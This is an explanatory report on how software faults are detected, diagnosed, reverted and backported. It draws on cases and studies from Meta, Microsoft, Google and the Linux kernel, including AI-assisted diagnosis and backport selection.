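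A single failure may also go unnoticed because most services have some failed requests all the time, for instance when users lose their connection. Suppose one request in 10,000 already fails for such reasons. In 8.3 hours the canary would normally record about 30 failures, and the fault would add about three. A count of 30 typically varies by chance by five or six, roughly its square root, so three more failures would not stand out. The extra failures would reach three times the chance variation only after nine million requests, which would take this canary more than ten days. If the fault produces its own error message, however, engineers can count that message separately, and one occurrence may be enough.

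### Why small effects take longer to see

Performance regressions make a program somewhat slower or more expensive to run without causing errors, so engineers have to find them in measurements that fluctuate anyway.

Meta looks for performance regressions before and after release. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system it uses before release. The system records real requests, replays them to the old and new versions of a program on nearly identical machines, and compares the results. Meta's largest platform for running web code uses more than half a million machines. The median regression ServiceLab detects there is only 0.14%, which would still require about 700 more machines.

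The replay differs from real use because ServiceLab discards writes to Meta's databases and blocks many calls to other live systems, so that tests don't alter real users' data. Some code therefore never runs in the test, and the test will miss any regression in it. A trial takes more than an hour on average, and engineers make thousands of changes to the platform each working day, so ServiceLab tests only the changes likely to have the largest effect.

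Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FBDetect*, describe the system that watches Meta's programs after release. FBDetect follows about 800,000 series of measurements and can detect a rise in processor use as small as 0.005%. Its median regression is 0.048%. The waiting time comes from this relationship:

**smallest detectable effect ∝ √(variance ÷ number of samples)**

A system needs four times as many samples to detect an effect half as large. Detecting a 0.048% effect instead of a 0.14% effect takes about eight and a half times as many, if the measurements vary equally. More servers provide more samples per hour, but Meta's servers also differ from each other, which raises the variance. Without a way to reduce that variance, FBDetect would need weeks to years of data to detect the smallest regressions.

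FBDetect reduces the variance by measuring small pieces of a program separately. Suppose a change raises total processor use by 0.005%, and the whole rise comes from one function that normally accounts for 0.1% of the total. The use of that function has gone up by 5%, which is much easier to see. With this and related methods, FBDetect cuts the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and gathers enough data in hours or days:

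| Service | Smallest rise it looks for | New data it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Web platform, large regressions | 3% | 3 hours |
| Web platform, small regressions | 0.005% | 4 hours, plus 6 to see whether the rise lasts |
| Advertising, quicker check | 0.2% | 1 day, plus 12 hours |
| Advertising, slower check | 0.1% | 9 days |
| Billing service with 16 servers | 0.5% | 1 day, plus 1 day |

The extra hours guard against false alarms. Measurements often jump because of a failed server, maintenance or a brief rush of users, and then return to normal. If Meta used a standard method of spotting sudden changes, 99.7% of its alarms would be false. Engineers soon ignore a system with that many false alarms, so they may notice real regressions sooner if the system waits longer before alerting them.

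Few organisations have Meta's traffic. A small one can expect results like those for the billing service, where FBDetect needs a day or two, even with much more frequent sampling, to find a regression 100 times as large as the smallest it can find on the web platform. The published medians also cover only the regressions that Meta detected, so they don't show how many smaller ones remain.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

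The canary formula assumes that a fault is equally likely to appear in every request. Some faults cannot appear until circumstances change, and then they appear everywhere.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 came from a dormant fault. Many customers could not reach Exchange Online, the company's email service, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The fault was in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the update had passed its load tests and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

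The fault concerned a lock, which lets only one part of a program use shared data at a time while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many parts were waiting that the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on servers with more processor cores, because more parts of the program could compete for the lock at once. Microsoft admitted in its report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), that its load testing "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores".

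Microsoft (2026) says in its final report that three conditions together set off the fault: some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. In the preliminary report, Microsoft said that nearly 14% of capacity was missing because of an unrelated problem from the day before, but in the final report it attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. Microsoft considers the combination normal and says the service would have coped with it without the fault.

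Once the first servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive.

Time to detection here depends on the starting point. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread failures began, so detection took at most about 20 minutes from the first harm. It took between 104 and 134 days from the July deployment.

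The long latent period also slowed the repair. Microsoft's tools for undoing a change work on recent ones, and this update was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) puts the start of the new update's rollout at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back, so engineers had to restore them in groups.

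A longer canary in July would probably not have helped, since three months of full deployment revealed nothing. A load test might have helped if it had used the newest servers, removed some of them and sent the rest more traffic than usual. Teams can look for such faults by creating the unusual conditions themselves while the old version is still available.

Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft said AI agents played no part in the outage. The outage is therefore not evidence about agent-written code.

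### Faults without visible symptoms

When monitoring fails, teams depend on users to complain. That works well for a crash and badly for anything that goes quietly missing.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a fault in Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that companies use to watch for suspicious activity. On 17 February 2025, a faulty change stopped some records of user logins from reaching the product. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November, 286 days later. Until then, the product's alerts and its search for unusual behaviour relied on incomplete data. The missing records were still available elsewhere in Microsoft's systems, but a customer who received no alert had no reason to suspect a fault, because the product also sends no alert when there is no suspicious activity.

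The same difference may explain how long some kernel faults last. In *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to the study of kernel faults, Qu (2026) suggests that deadlocks last about half as long as race conditions because a deadlock eventually freezes the machine and someone notices. A race condition can silently corrupt data and cause a failure much later in an unrelated part of the program. Even when users report that failure, they describe where it appeared rather than where the fault is.

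Audits and fuzzing don't depend on users to find faults. Fuzzing tries random inputs, which mostly reveals crashes and is much less useful for finding race conditions, because the same input may fail once and then work a thousand times. A person or AI model reading the code can notice a fault without seeing a failure, which is how the AI searches of 2026 could find flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. However, an audit happens only when somebody decides to pay for one, and rarely used code may never be audited.

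Teams can also add checks that make silent faults visible. A simple comparison of the number of logins Microsoft recorded with the number that reached Defender would have revealed the missing ones. But each check has to be designed for a particular kind of loss, so someone has to think of that loss first.

### Does it help if the author is still around?

Qu's second study also compared who had repaired each kernel fault:

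| Who fixed the fault | Share of faults | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The person who introduced it | 29.7% | 0.88 years |
| Someone else | 70.3% | 2.59 years |

Developers fixed faults in their own code about three times faster than other people did. Qu concludes that ownership matters, because developers know the assumptions behind their code and monitor it, and recommends that they stay responsible for what they write.

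That explanation is plausible, but the figures show only a correlation. They measure the time to a fix, so they can't show whether authors notice faults sooner or just repair them sooner. Causation may also run partly the other way, since authors can fix only the faults that come to light while they are still working on the project.

An invented example shows how large that effect could be. A project has 100 faults, of which 50 are noticed after six months and 50 after five years, regardless of who wrote the code. All the authors leave after two years. Before leaving, they fix 30 of the early faults, and their colleagues fix the other 20 early faults and later all 50 late ones. Faults fixed by their own authors therefore last half a year on average and the others 3.7 years, a sevenfold difference, even though the authors' presence didn't help anyone notice a fault sooner. A fairer test would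 compare similar faults, some whose authors had stayed and some whose authors had left.

Qu also found that faults from weekend commits lasted 45% longer than those from weekdays, and attributes this to fewer reviewers being around. Weekend contributors may also work on less-used parts of the kernel, where faults last longer. The 117 "super-reviewers" fixed faults that were 1.1 years old on average, but a low average was one of the criteria for being included in the group.

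How the self-fix result applies to agent-written code depends on which explanation is right. If authors are faster because they remember why they wrote the code as they did, an agent is at a disadvantage. A later session has only the code and the commit message, unless someone saved a record of the agent's reasoning. The person who approved the change may know even less about it. On the other hand, an agent can reread the whole component in minutes, and it remains available when a human author might have changed jobs.

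If the advantage comes from attention instead, the remedy is organisational. A human author tends to recognise a complaint about their own work. An agent that has finished its task isn't watching anything, so an alert won't reach anyone useful unless the team has named a person to receive it or set it up to start a new agent. If the difference mostly reflects who was still around, it is weak evidence about agents.

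### Regressions in the coding agents themselves

Coding agents are also software, and their developers change them unusually often. Besides the AI model, an agent includes a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and controls how much of the earlier work the model receives at each step. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source harnesses published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

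To see whether the updates made the agents better, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. The later releases did not solve significantly more tasks than the early ones, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that users typically pay for.

Each specific decline in quality that the researchers describe came from a change that had passed all of the project's automated checks. Those checks test whether each part of the harness does what its programmers intended, but not how well the model works with the result. For example, a change to how the harness shortens old conversation history can work as intended and still leave the model without a detail it needs. Changes to this part of the harness and to the part that communicates with the model were most often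 associated with declines.

Users noticed that something was wrong but usually blamed the model. Some harnesses also update without the user's approval, so users may not know that anything has changed. If users report the wrong cause, developers can end up looking for the fault in the wrong place.

The study provides stronger evidence of the rise in cost than of small changes in ability. If an agent solves about half of 50 tasks, the result for one release has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, although using the same tasks each time reduces the uncertainty somewhat. To catch a decline of two or three points before release, a project would need far more runs, and the researchers suspect that projects don't already do this because of the cost. Monitoring tokens per task would be cheap by comparison and should have revealed the doubling.

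### How well can AI diagnose an incident?

Diagnosis begins after someone notices a fault, so in the harm model it is part of the time to rollback. AI models that diagnose failures well could shorten that time, but the public evidence is weak and dated.

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed anything that revealed the cause, gave eight AI models the title and a short summary of each incident, and asked what had gone wrong. They compared the answers with the engineers' explanations. Every model had modest scores, and the scores for proposed remedies were also low. Showing a model five similar past incidents helped a little.

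These results probably underestimate what AI can do. The newest model in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The models also had no access to logs, code or recent changes, which an engineer would look at first. For one incident, the summary states only that Gmail delivered messages late around the world on 27 April 2022. Neither a person nor a model could have worked out from this that the cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail manages traffic.

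The scoring is also a problem because it measures how closely an answer resembles the official explanation in wording or meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that an answer can score well and still give the wrong cause. On the Azure incidents, the best model scored 82 out of 100 for similarity of meaning and the worst scored 77, so the measure hardly separates them. The older GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-5.2 on this measure for all five companies, which may reflect its writing style more than its skill at diagnosis. Scores may also be inflated because the reports are public and some models may have seen the answers in training.

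Diagnosis is much more reliable when a test reproduces the failure. Google's culprit finder runs the failing test on successive versions of the code, repeating it where results are inconsistent, until it finds the change where the test began to fail. Engineers checked more than 250 of its conclusions by hand and found only five wrong, according to Kondareddy and colleagues. The method needs a test that fails, and Microsoft had none for the fault in its gateway servers.

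## How does a revert work, and when can it be automatic?

Once engineers know which change caused a failure, the quickest remedy is often to undo it. They undo it in the source code with a revert, which is usually easy for a change made an hour ago but can be impractical for one made last year. Google lets software revert some changes without human approval, but only when several failing tests point to the same change.

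### What a revert does to the source

A revert is a new commit that undoes the faulty one. Both commits stay in the history, and a programmer can later revert the revert to restore the change.

If the faulty commit is the most recent one, Git takes the difference between the versions before and after it and applies it backwards, which returns the files to exactly their earlier state. If other programmers have added commits since then, restoring the old files would throw away their work, so Git instead uses a three-way merge, the same procedure it uses to combine two lines of development, according to *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025). *Decentralized Evolution and Consolidation of RDF Graphs* (2019), which applies the method to graph data, identifies the three versions as the one just after the faulty commit, the one just before it, and the newest one.

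Git starts from the version just after the faulty commit and compares the other two with it, piece by piece:

- Where only the older version differs, Git takes the older text, which undoes the faulty change.
- Where only the newest version differs, Git keeps the newest text, which preserves later work.
- Where both differ, and not in the same way, Git reports a conflict and a person has to decide.

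Suppose the online shop's faulty change altered two rules in its checkout code, and colleagues edited the same file afterwards:

| Rule | Before the faulty change | Just after it | Newest version | Result of the revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Subtract before tax | Subtract after tax | Subtract after tax | Subtract before tax |
| Delivery | $5 | $5 | $6 | $6 |
| Rounding | To the nearest cent | Down | Down, except for gift cards | Conflict |

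The rounding rule needs a person because a colleague wrote the gift-card exception for a rule that the revert would remove.

Git compares only text, so a revert can go through without a conflict and still break the program. For example, if the faulty commit added a function that a newer file uses, the revert removes the function and the program no longer builds. A team therefore has to test a revert like any other change.

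Conflicts become more likely as changes accumulate. If each later change has a chance *q* of touching the same lines, the chance that a revert still applies cleanly after *n* changes is:

**chance of a clean revert = (1 − q)^n**

With 30 merges a day and a *q* of one in a thousand, the shop could cleanly revert 97% of its changes after a day, 41% after 30 days and 5% after 100 days. Real changes are less evenly spread across the code, so a change to a busy file may conflict within hours, while a change to an abandoned driver may still revert cleanly after ten years. But half the faults in the Linux kernel data lasted longer than eight months, and for many of those a simple revert may no longer work.

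Sometimes the easiest way to remove a faulty change is to revert other changes along with it. In *What to do if your merged PR got reverted?*, a thread on the forum of the machine learning library PyTorch, one respondent describes a series of pull requests that were reverted together, and suggests that the questioner's change may only have conflicted with the one the maintainers wanted to remove. Some of the others carried a comment that they had to be reverted so that another change could be reverted properly.

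Reverting a merge causes a different problem. When a team merges a branch, Git records that the branch's commits have been merged. Linus Torvalds, who created Git, explains in Git's *revert a faulty merge* that reverting the merge undoes its changes to the files but not this record. If the developers then repair the branch and merge it again, Git brings in only the repairs. The original work stays missing until someone reverts the revert.

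### Three ways to take a change out of service

A team can stop faulty code from running by reverting it, redeploying an earlier version, or switching off a feature flag, a setting that controls whether a running program uses a particular piece of code.

| Method | What the team does | What else it undoes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert and deploy | Adds a commit that undoes the change, then builds, tests and deploys the result | Nothing, unless later changes depend on the faulty one | Usually the slowest, and may cause conflicts |
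| Redeploy an earlier version | Puts a version that it has already built back on the machines | Every change since that version | The fault stays in the source and returns with the next deployment |
| Switch off a feature flag | Changes one setting | Nothing outside that feature | Works only if programmers added the flag beforehand |

Redeploying the old version is fast because it already exists. But a team that goes back to last week's version also loses a week of other work, perhaps including security fixes. The old version must also be able to read any data the new one has written. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) notes that a system can easily roll back source code automatically, while changes to data or its structure may need manual work.

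*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature flag from Microsoft. Some characters are invisible on screen but readable by a language model, so an attacker could use them to hide instructions. Microsoft's programmers wrote a function that removes these characters from a user's request. The program runs the function if the flag is on, and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. If the function started to damage ordinary requests, an engineer could turn the flag off without deploying anything.

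A flag doesn't help if the fault is in code it doesn't control, or if the old path has stopped working because nobody uses it. Flags also make testing harder, since ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings. Under pressure, a team may switch off the feature or redeploy first and revert the source later.

### The Linux kernel's deadlines

The Linux kernel's *Handling regressions* tells developers to always consider reverting the change that caused a regression, because "it's often the quickest and least dangerous way" to fix it. They can add a corrected version later, which should be straightforward because reviewers have already seen most of the code.

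The time limits start when someone has identified the change responsible, and end when the repair enters the main version of the kernel:

| Regression | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Severe, or a problem for many users | Two or three days |
| Already in a recent release | By the Sunday after next, or within the same week if the cause emerges early and the repair is simple |
| Any other | Within three weeks |
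| Any other that users can easily live with, such as a slight slowdown | One or two weeks more |

These are guidelines, and developers may take longer if a hasty repair could do more damage. The rules also discourage delaying repairs until the next development cycle, unless the repair is extraordinarily risky or the faulty change is more than a year old.

Torvalds restated the policy on 22 January 2026, writing that a user's complaint should basically lead to an immediate fix, possibly a "revert and rethink". Six days later he explained that "immediate" should generally mean within a week for a regression with a known cause. He also argued that reverting protects maintainers from burnout, because it removes a pending problem that people keep asking them about. In his view, developers are sometimes too attached to their changes and see a revert as too drastic.

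Nobody is paid to enforce these limits, but a volunteer, Thorsten Leemhuis, tracks regressions with a program he wrote. Torvalds reads the program's weekly reports when deciding whether a new version is ready.

The rules don't cover the months or years before anyone notices a fault, or the time spent searching for the change that caused it. They also apply only to regressions, so they set no deadline for a feature that never worked properly.

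*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) searched the Linux kernel's commit messages for reverts that named an earlier commit. Developers had reverted 2.81% of the patches they wrote entirely by hand, after a median of 60 days. They had reverted about 0.3% of the patches they made with tools, such as those generated from a standard pattern. Tools tend to handle simpler repairs, so this difference doesn't show that tools make better patches. The percentages are minimums, since the search missed any revert whose message did not identify the original commit.

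### When fixing forward is better

A revert removes the useful parts of a change along with the fault and leaves the original task undone. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, points out that undoing a change makes the program build again but doesn't solve the problem within the change. Whether a revert is worthwhile depends on how much harm the fault would do until it is fixed.

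Suppose the shop can undo a change in 45 minutes. Writing, testing and deploying a fix takes three hours, and one fix in five fails and requires another attempt, so fixing forward takes 3.75 hours on average. Undoing the change also removes a useful feature for 40 hours, which loses the shop one order an hour.

| Harm from the fault | Orders lost by undoing the change | Orders lost by fixing forward |
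|---|---|---|
| 20 orders an hour | 15 + 40 = 55 | 75 |
| 2 orders an hour | 1.5 + 40 = 41.5 | 7.5 |

The two options cost the same at about 13 orders an hour. Above that rate, the shop should undo the change, and below it, fix forward. A faster or more reliable way of writing fixes would raise the threshold.

Meta is trying to do this with AI for performance regressions. In a post on its engineering blog, Meta (2026) says that engineers used to have two choices when a pull request made a program slower. They could undo it, which delayed their work, or ignore it, which wasted computing power. Its new AI Regression Solver adds a third:

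1. FBDetect, Meta's monitoring system, detects the regression, and mostly conventional methods trace it to a pull request.
2. A coding agent looks up which functions became slower and which lines the pull request changed.
3. The agent consults written advice from experienced engineers. For example, if the extra cost comes from recording events in a log, the program can record only a sample of them.
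4. The agent writes a new pull request with a fix and sends it to the author of the original change for review.

Meta says automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. It doesn't report how often authors accept the agent's fixes, how often those fixes cause new faults, or how much sooner the regressions end.

Performance regressions are well suited to this approach because most do little harm per hour, so a fix can wait for review. During an outage, however, fixing forward may be riskier than rolling back because developers have little time to test the new code, as *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* warns. An AI-written fix is also another agent-written change that someone has to review. If the agent produces fixes faster than authors can read them, the regressions stay live while the fixes wait.

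### How bisection finds the faulty change

To revert a faulty change, a team first has to find it. If a test passed on yesterday's code and fails on today's, the standard method is bisection. A program runs the test on the version halfway between the two. If the test passes, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault came at that version or earlier. Each run halves the number of changes that could be at fault, so 30 changes need at most five runs and 1,000 need ten.

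Bisection depends on the test giving the right answer every time. Many tests are flaky, which means that they sometimes fail although the code is correct, for instance because the machine was overloaded. One such failure can send the search the wrong way. Suppose there are eight changes and the seventh is faulty:

1. The program tests the code as of change 4. The test should pass but happens to fail, so the program rules out changes 5 to 8.
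2. The test passes at change 2, so the program rules out changes 1 and 2.
3. The test passes at change 3. Only change 4 remains, and the program names it as the culprit.

Every result after the first was correct, and the outcome shows no sign of a mistake. If a test falsely fails 5% of the time and a search runs it on five sound versions, the chance of at least one false failure is 23%.

Rerunning failed tests is one remedy. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Google the accuracy of this method levels off as the number of reruns increases, while the computing resources used keep rising. One reason is that failures are often not independent. A test that fails because of the time of day will probably fail again a minute later. Kondareddy and colleagues explain that Google's build system also stores the results of failed builds, so an immediate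 rerun may return the same wrong result.

Google's culprit finder therefore works with probabilities. It gives each suspect a probability of being the culprit, and it also considers the possibility that there is no culprit and the original failure was a false alarm. After each test run, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. With four suspects and a test that falsely fails 10% of the time, they change as follows:

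| Possible culprit | At the start | After the test fails at change 2 | After it fails there again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 20% | 43.5% | 49.3% |
| Change 2 | 20% | 43.5% | 49.3% |
| Change 3 | 20% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Change 4 | 20% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 20% | 4.3% | 0.5% |

Ordinary bisection would have ruled out changes 3 and 4 after a single failure, but the probabilistic method keeps them as candidates, so later results can correct a false failure. The search stops when one possibility is more than 99.99% likely. It can also start with unequal probabilities, for example by giving more weight to changes in code closely connected to the failing test.

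The method assumes that a test never passes on faulty code. If a single run passes at change 2, the probability that change 1 or 2 caused the fault drops to zero. Race conditions can violate this assumption, because a test for one may pass many times before it fails. If the test passes by chance on faulty code, the method rules out the change that caused the fault and leaves only later changes as candidates.

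### When Google reverts without asking

Reverting a change automatically requires stronger evidence than telling its author about a failure. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) studies how much evidence is enough. It takes 25,137 changes that Google's culprit finder flagged over about three and a half months and compares the tool's conclusions with the results of extensive further test runs.

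The culprit finder investigates each broken test separately. In one 28-day period, 99.54% of its verdicts were correct, but only 77.37% of the changes that it named were really at fault. Both figures can be true because a faulty change often breaks many tests. Take 10,000 verdicts, and suppose that each wrong one names a different innocent change:

| | Verdicts | Changes named |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,954 | 157 |
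| Wrong | 46 | 46 |
| Share correct | 99.54% | 77.3% |

In this example, the 157 faulty changes broke about 63 tests each. The resulting 9,954 correct verdicts make up most of the verdicts but add only 157 changes to the list, while each wrong verdict adds a different change. Any system that acts on alerts could have the same problem, with alerts that are far more accurate than its actions.

If Google had reverted every change that the culprit finder named, it would have made about 300 to 500 reverts a day, roughly 20 to 130 of them wrong. The author of a wrongly reverted change has to investigate another team's tests, which the change never affected. This burden falls most heavily on authors of core libraries, whose changes affect so many tests that they are more likely to be blamed for flaky ones. When earlier automatic systems made too many mistakes, some of these authors opted out, so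 their faulty changes were no longer reverted automatically, even though a fault in a core library can disrupt the most people.

Google's existing safeguard was to revert a change only if the culprit finder had identified it as the cause of at least ten broken targets, where a target is a test or a program that the system tries to build. The culprit finder investigates each target separately, so it is unlikely to pick the same wrong change ten times. But most faulty changes break fewer than ten targets, so the rule misses them.

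SafeRevert replaces the rule with a machine learning model that scores each suspected change. Besides the number of broken targets, the model uses the size of the change, the words in its description, and how often the failing tests have been flaky. The history of flakiness helped most. A group of inputs that included the number of reviewers and whether a program had written the change helped least. That result predates most of today's coding agents, so it may not hold for their code.

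The researchers trained the model on the first two and a half months of data, chose its settings on the next two weeks, and tested it on the last two weeks. They required that fewer than 1% of its reverts be wrong.

| Final two weeks | Ten-target rule | SafeRevert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reverts | 860 | 1,823 |
| Share of faulty changes reverted | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Share of reverts that were wrong | 1.5% | 0.5% |
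| Wrong reverts per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

SafeRevert caught about twice as many faulty changes with fewer mistakes. It still left about 1,450 for people to handle over two weeks, or roughly 100 a day. The test used past data, and the researchers caution that the model may have had information that would not be available in time for a real decision. Waiting for more test results makes a revert safer, but other developers have to work with broken code in the meantime.

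Automatic reverts of this kind work only for faults that break an existing test. The tests in the study run on a single machine, without a network, in under 15 minutes, so the system cannot catch faults that appear only when several services communicate. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to diagnose such failures from the tests' logs. It helps developers find the cause, a more modest task than deciding to undo someone's change.

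In 2025, Kondareddy and colleagues wrote that Google's guideline was to prefer undoing a faulty change to fixing it with another change, but that automatic reverts were still limited to changes that broke at least ten targets. They argued that the number of broken targets is a good proxy for the disruption a faulty change causes, since a change that breaks more targets tends to hold up more developers and releases. In an opt-in trial of a new version, about 2% of the reverts that engineers checked by hand were wrong, close to the ten-target rule's 1.5% in the earlier study. Google's automated checks had missed two of the five errors. The Google Research publication list for Tim A. D. Henderson, SafeRevert's lead author, shows no later paper on automatic reverts.

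More agent-written code would make the same error rate harder to tolerate. With six times as many faulty changes, SafeRevert's 0.6 wrong reverts a day would become 3.6. But a wrong revert may be less disruptive when an agent wrote the change, because the agent can investigate and resubmit it without interrupting a person. This would justify a lower standard of evidence for reverting agent-written changes, except where the revert could do harm, such as by removing a security fix.

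### How often rollback ends an incident

Rollback ends only a minority of serious incidents, at least in the services that Chen and colleagues studied. They examined high-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, and assigned each one a main remedy:

| Remedy | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised measures | 22.4% |
| The service recovered on its own | 19.7% |
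| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Corrected configuration | 13.0% |
| Repaired or expanded infrastructure | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| New or corrected code | 7.6% |

The 15.2% consists of incidents where engineers rolled back a deployment (8.9% of all incidents) or a configuration change (6.3%). Engineers also ended some incidents by disabling a feature, but the study counts those as corrected configuration, a category that also includes adding a feature and makes up 7.6% of all incidents.

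Rollback isn't more common mainly because many incidents don't start with a change to the software. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, caused 27.2% of the incidents, and customers' mistakes caused another 14.1%. An older version of the program would run on the same broken hardware and receive the same bad requests.

Faulty code and configuration caused 46% of the incidents, and engineers used rollback in at most about a third of these cases. Sometimes there was no good earlier state to return to. One service had never checked the format of the files that customers uploaded to train a model, so the first badly formatted file caused a failure. In other cases, a fixed limit that had worked for months became too low when traffic surged.

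Engineers may also not know the cause in time. In these incidents, they often dealt with the symptoms first, for example by blocking a user who had bypassed a limit on request size. Code faults caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code fix, because writing, testing and deploying new code took too long.

The study covers one company, and its data end in early 2024. It also gives each incident a single label, which hides cases where engineers combined several remedies. The shares could be quite different for a service whose incidents come mainly from frequent code changes. Even for such a service, rollback would need a recent change to undo and an earlier version that still worked.

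## How do fixes reach people who already run the code?

A company that runs its own website can remove a faulty change from every machine that serves its users, but developers can't do this for code that other people install. The Linux kernel runs on billions of phones, servers and other devices, many of which use versions that are years old. A fix to the newest version reaches those older devices only after someone adapts it to the older version, packages it and installs it.

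### One fix on its way to users

Kernel developers fix a bug first on the main development line, called the mainline. When they publish a new version, they also start a stable branch, a copy of that version that receives fixes but no new features. Most stable branches last two or three months, but maintainers support some, called long-term branches, for up to six years. A backport is a fix applied to one of these older branches.

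Most users get their kernel from a distribution, a complete operating system such as Debian or Ubuntu. Most distributions take their kernel from a stable or long-term branch.

Copy Fail, a security flaw from 2017, shows how long a fix can take to reach users. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use the flaw to gain full control. Paul Menzel, whose institute builds its own kernels, listed most of the dates below in a question to Greg Kroah-Hartman, the main maintainer of the stable branches. Kroah-Hartman replied in *Re: copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier* (2026).

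| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the mainline fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | The fix appears in a test version of the main line | 0 |
| 11 April | The two newest branches, 6.18 and 6.19, receive it | 6 |
| 29 April | Details of the flaw become public | 24 |
| 30 April | Branches 6.12, 6.6, 6.1 and 5.15 receive it | 25 |
| 30 April | Debian packages the repaired 6.12 kernel | 25 |

The fix was delayed for the older branches because it could not be applied to them unchanged. Other parts of the code had changed since those versions, according to messages in *Re: CVE-2026-31431: CopyFail* (2026), a thread on the oss-security mailing list. Kroah-Hartman said a first attempt had failed and nobody had then taken the time to adapt the patch.

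Debian's *accepted linux 61285 1 source into stable security* (2026) lists changes from 6.12.75 onwards, so users who wanted this fix also had to accept the other changes from 11 kernel releases. They then had to install Debian's package and restart their machines.

### What a stable branch accepts

Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* sets the conditions for backporting a fix. The fix, or an equivalent, must already be in the main line, be obviously correct and tested, and be no longer than 100 lines including context. It must also solve a real problem, such as a crash, corrupted data or a security hole. The rules exclude "theoretical" race conditions unless someone explains how to exploit them. Race conditions already last longer than most faults on the main line, and this rule may keep some in older branches longer still.

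Once the maintainers have chosen a set of patches, reviewers have 48 hours to object. The maintainers then publish a trial version, called a release candidate, for volunteers to test, and finally publish the release.

Developers add "Cc: stable" to a commit message to request a backport, and "Fixes:" to identify the commit that caused the fault, so that maintainers can tell which branches contain it. If the faulty commit first appeared in version 6.10, the 6.12 branch needs the fix, but the 6.6 branch doesn't unless someone has backported the faulty commit there. Under the Linux kernel documentation's rules on regressions, developers should use both tags for regression fixes, because "Fixes:" alone does not guarantee a backport.

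Many useful fixes have neither tag, so someone has to look for them. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports on a talk by Sasha Levin, who maintains the stable branches with Kroah-Hartman. Levin said that the work means reviewing about 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. A program called AUTOSEL narrows the choice:

1. It compares each new commit with past ones and looks up whether the maintainers backported those.
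2. Several language models vote on whether to backport the new commit.
3. If enough of them vote in favour, AUTOSEL sends the proposal to the kernel's mailing lists with a written explanation.
4. The maintainers decide.

By March 2026 the explanations had become long analyses under the heading "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus". One, in Levin, in *[PATCH AUTOSEL 6.19] drm/amd/display*, recommends a three-line fix for AMD graphics cards that were showing wrong colours. The fix had neither tag, but AUTOSEL traced the fault to a November 2025 commit and concluded that only the 6.19 branch needed it.

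A less successful analysis from the same day concerned a patch to the code that handles keyboards, mice and other input devices. When a device sent less data than expected, the kernel filled the gap with zeros, which could overwrite memory used for something else. The patch made the kernel reject such data instead. The analysis rated the risk as very low, even though it mentioned that some devices might depend on the zeros and quoted the maintainer's remark that they might have to "say sorry" for breaking some.

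Six days later Thorsten Leemhuis, the volunteer who tracks kernel regressions, pointed out that the patch had stopped a handheld computer, the GPD Win 5, from working. A user had posted a repair hours before AUTOSEL sent its recommendation, but the analysis didn't mention it. One case is little evidence of how often AUTOSEL is wrong, but it shows that a patch can look safe in an analysis when evidence against it is already public.

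### How long fixes take to arrive

The most detailed study of this process is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*. They examined 21 branches from eight distributions, along with seven long-term branches, using three measures:

- Patch delay is the time from a patch's arrival on the main line to its arrival in an older branch.
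- Patch rate is the number of patches that a branch takes per day.
- The bug inheritance ratio is the share of new mainline faults that a branch also takes in, counted from the day the branch began.

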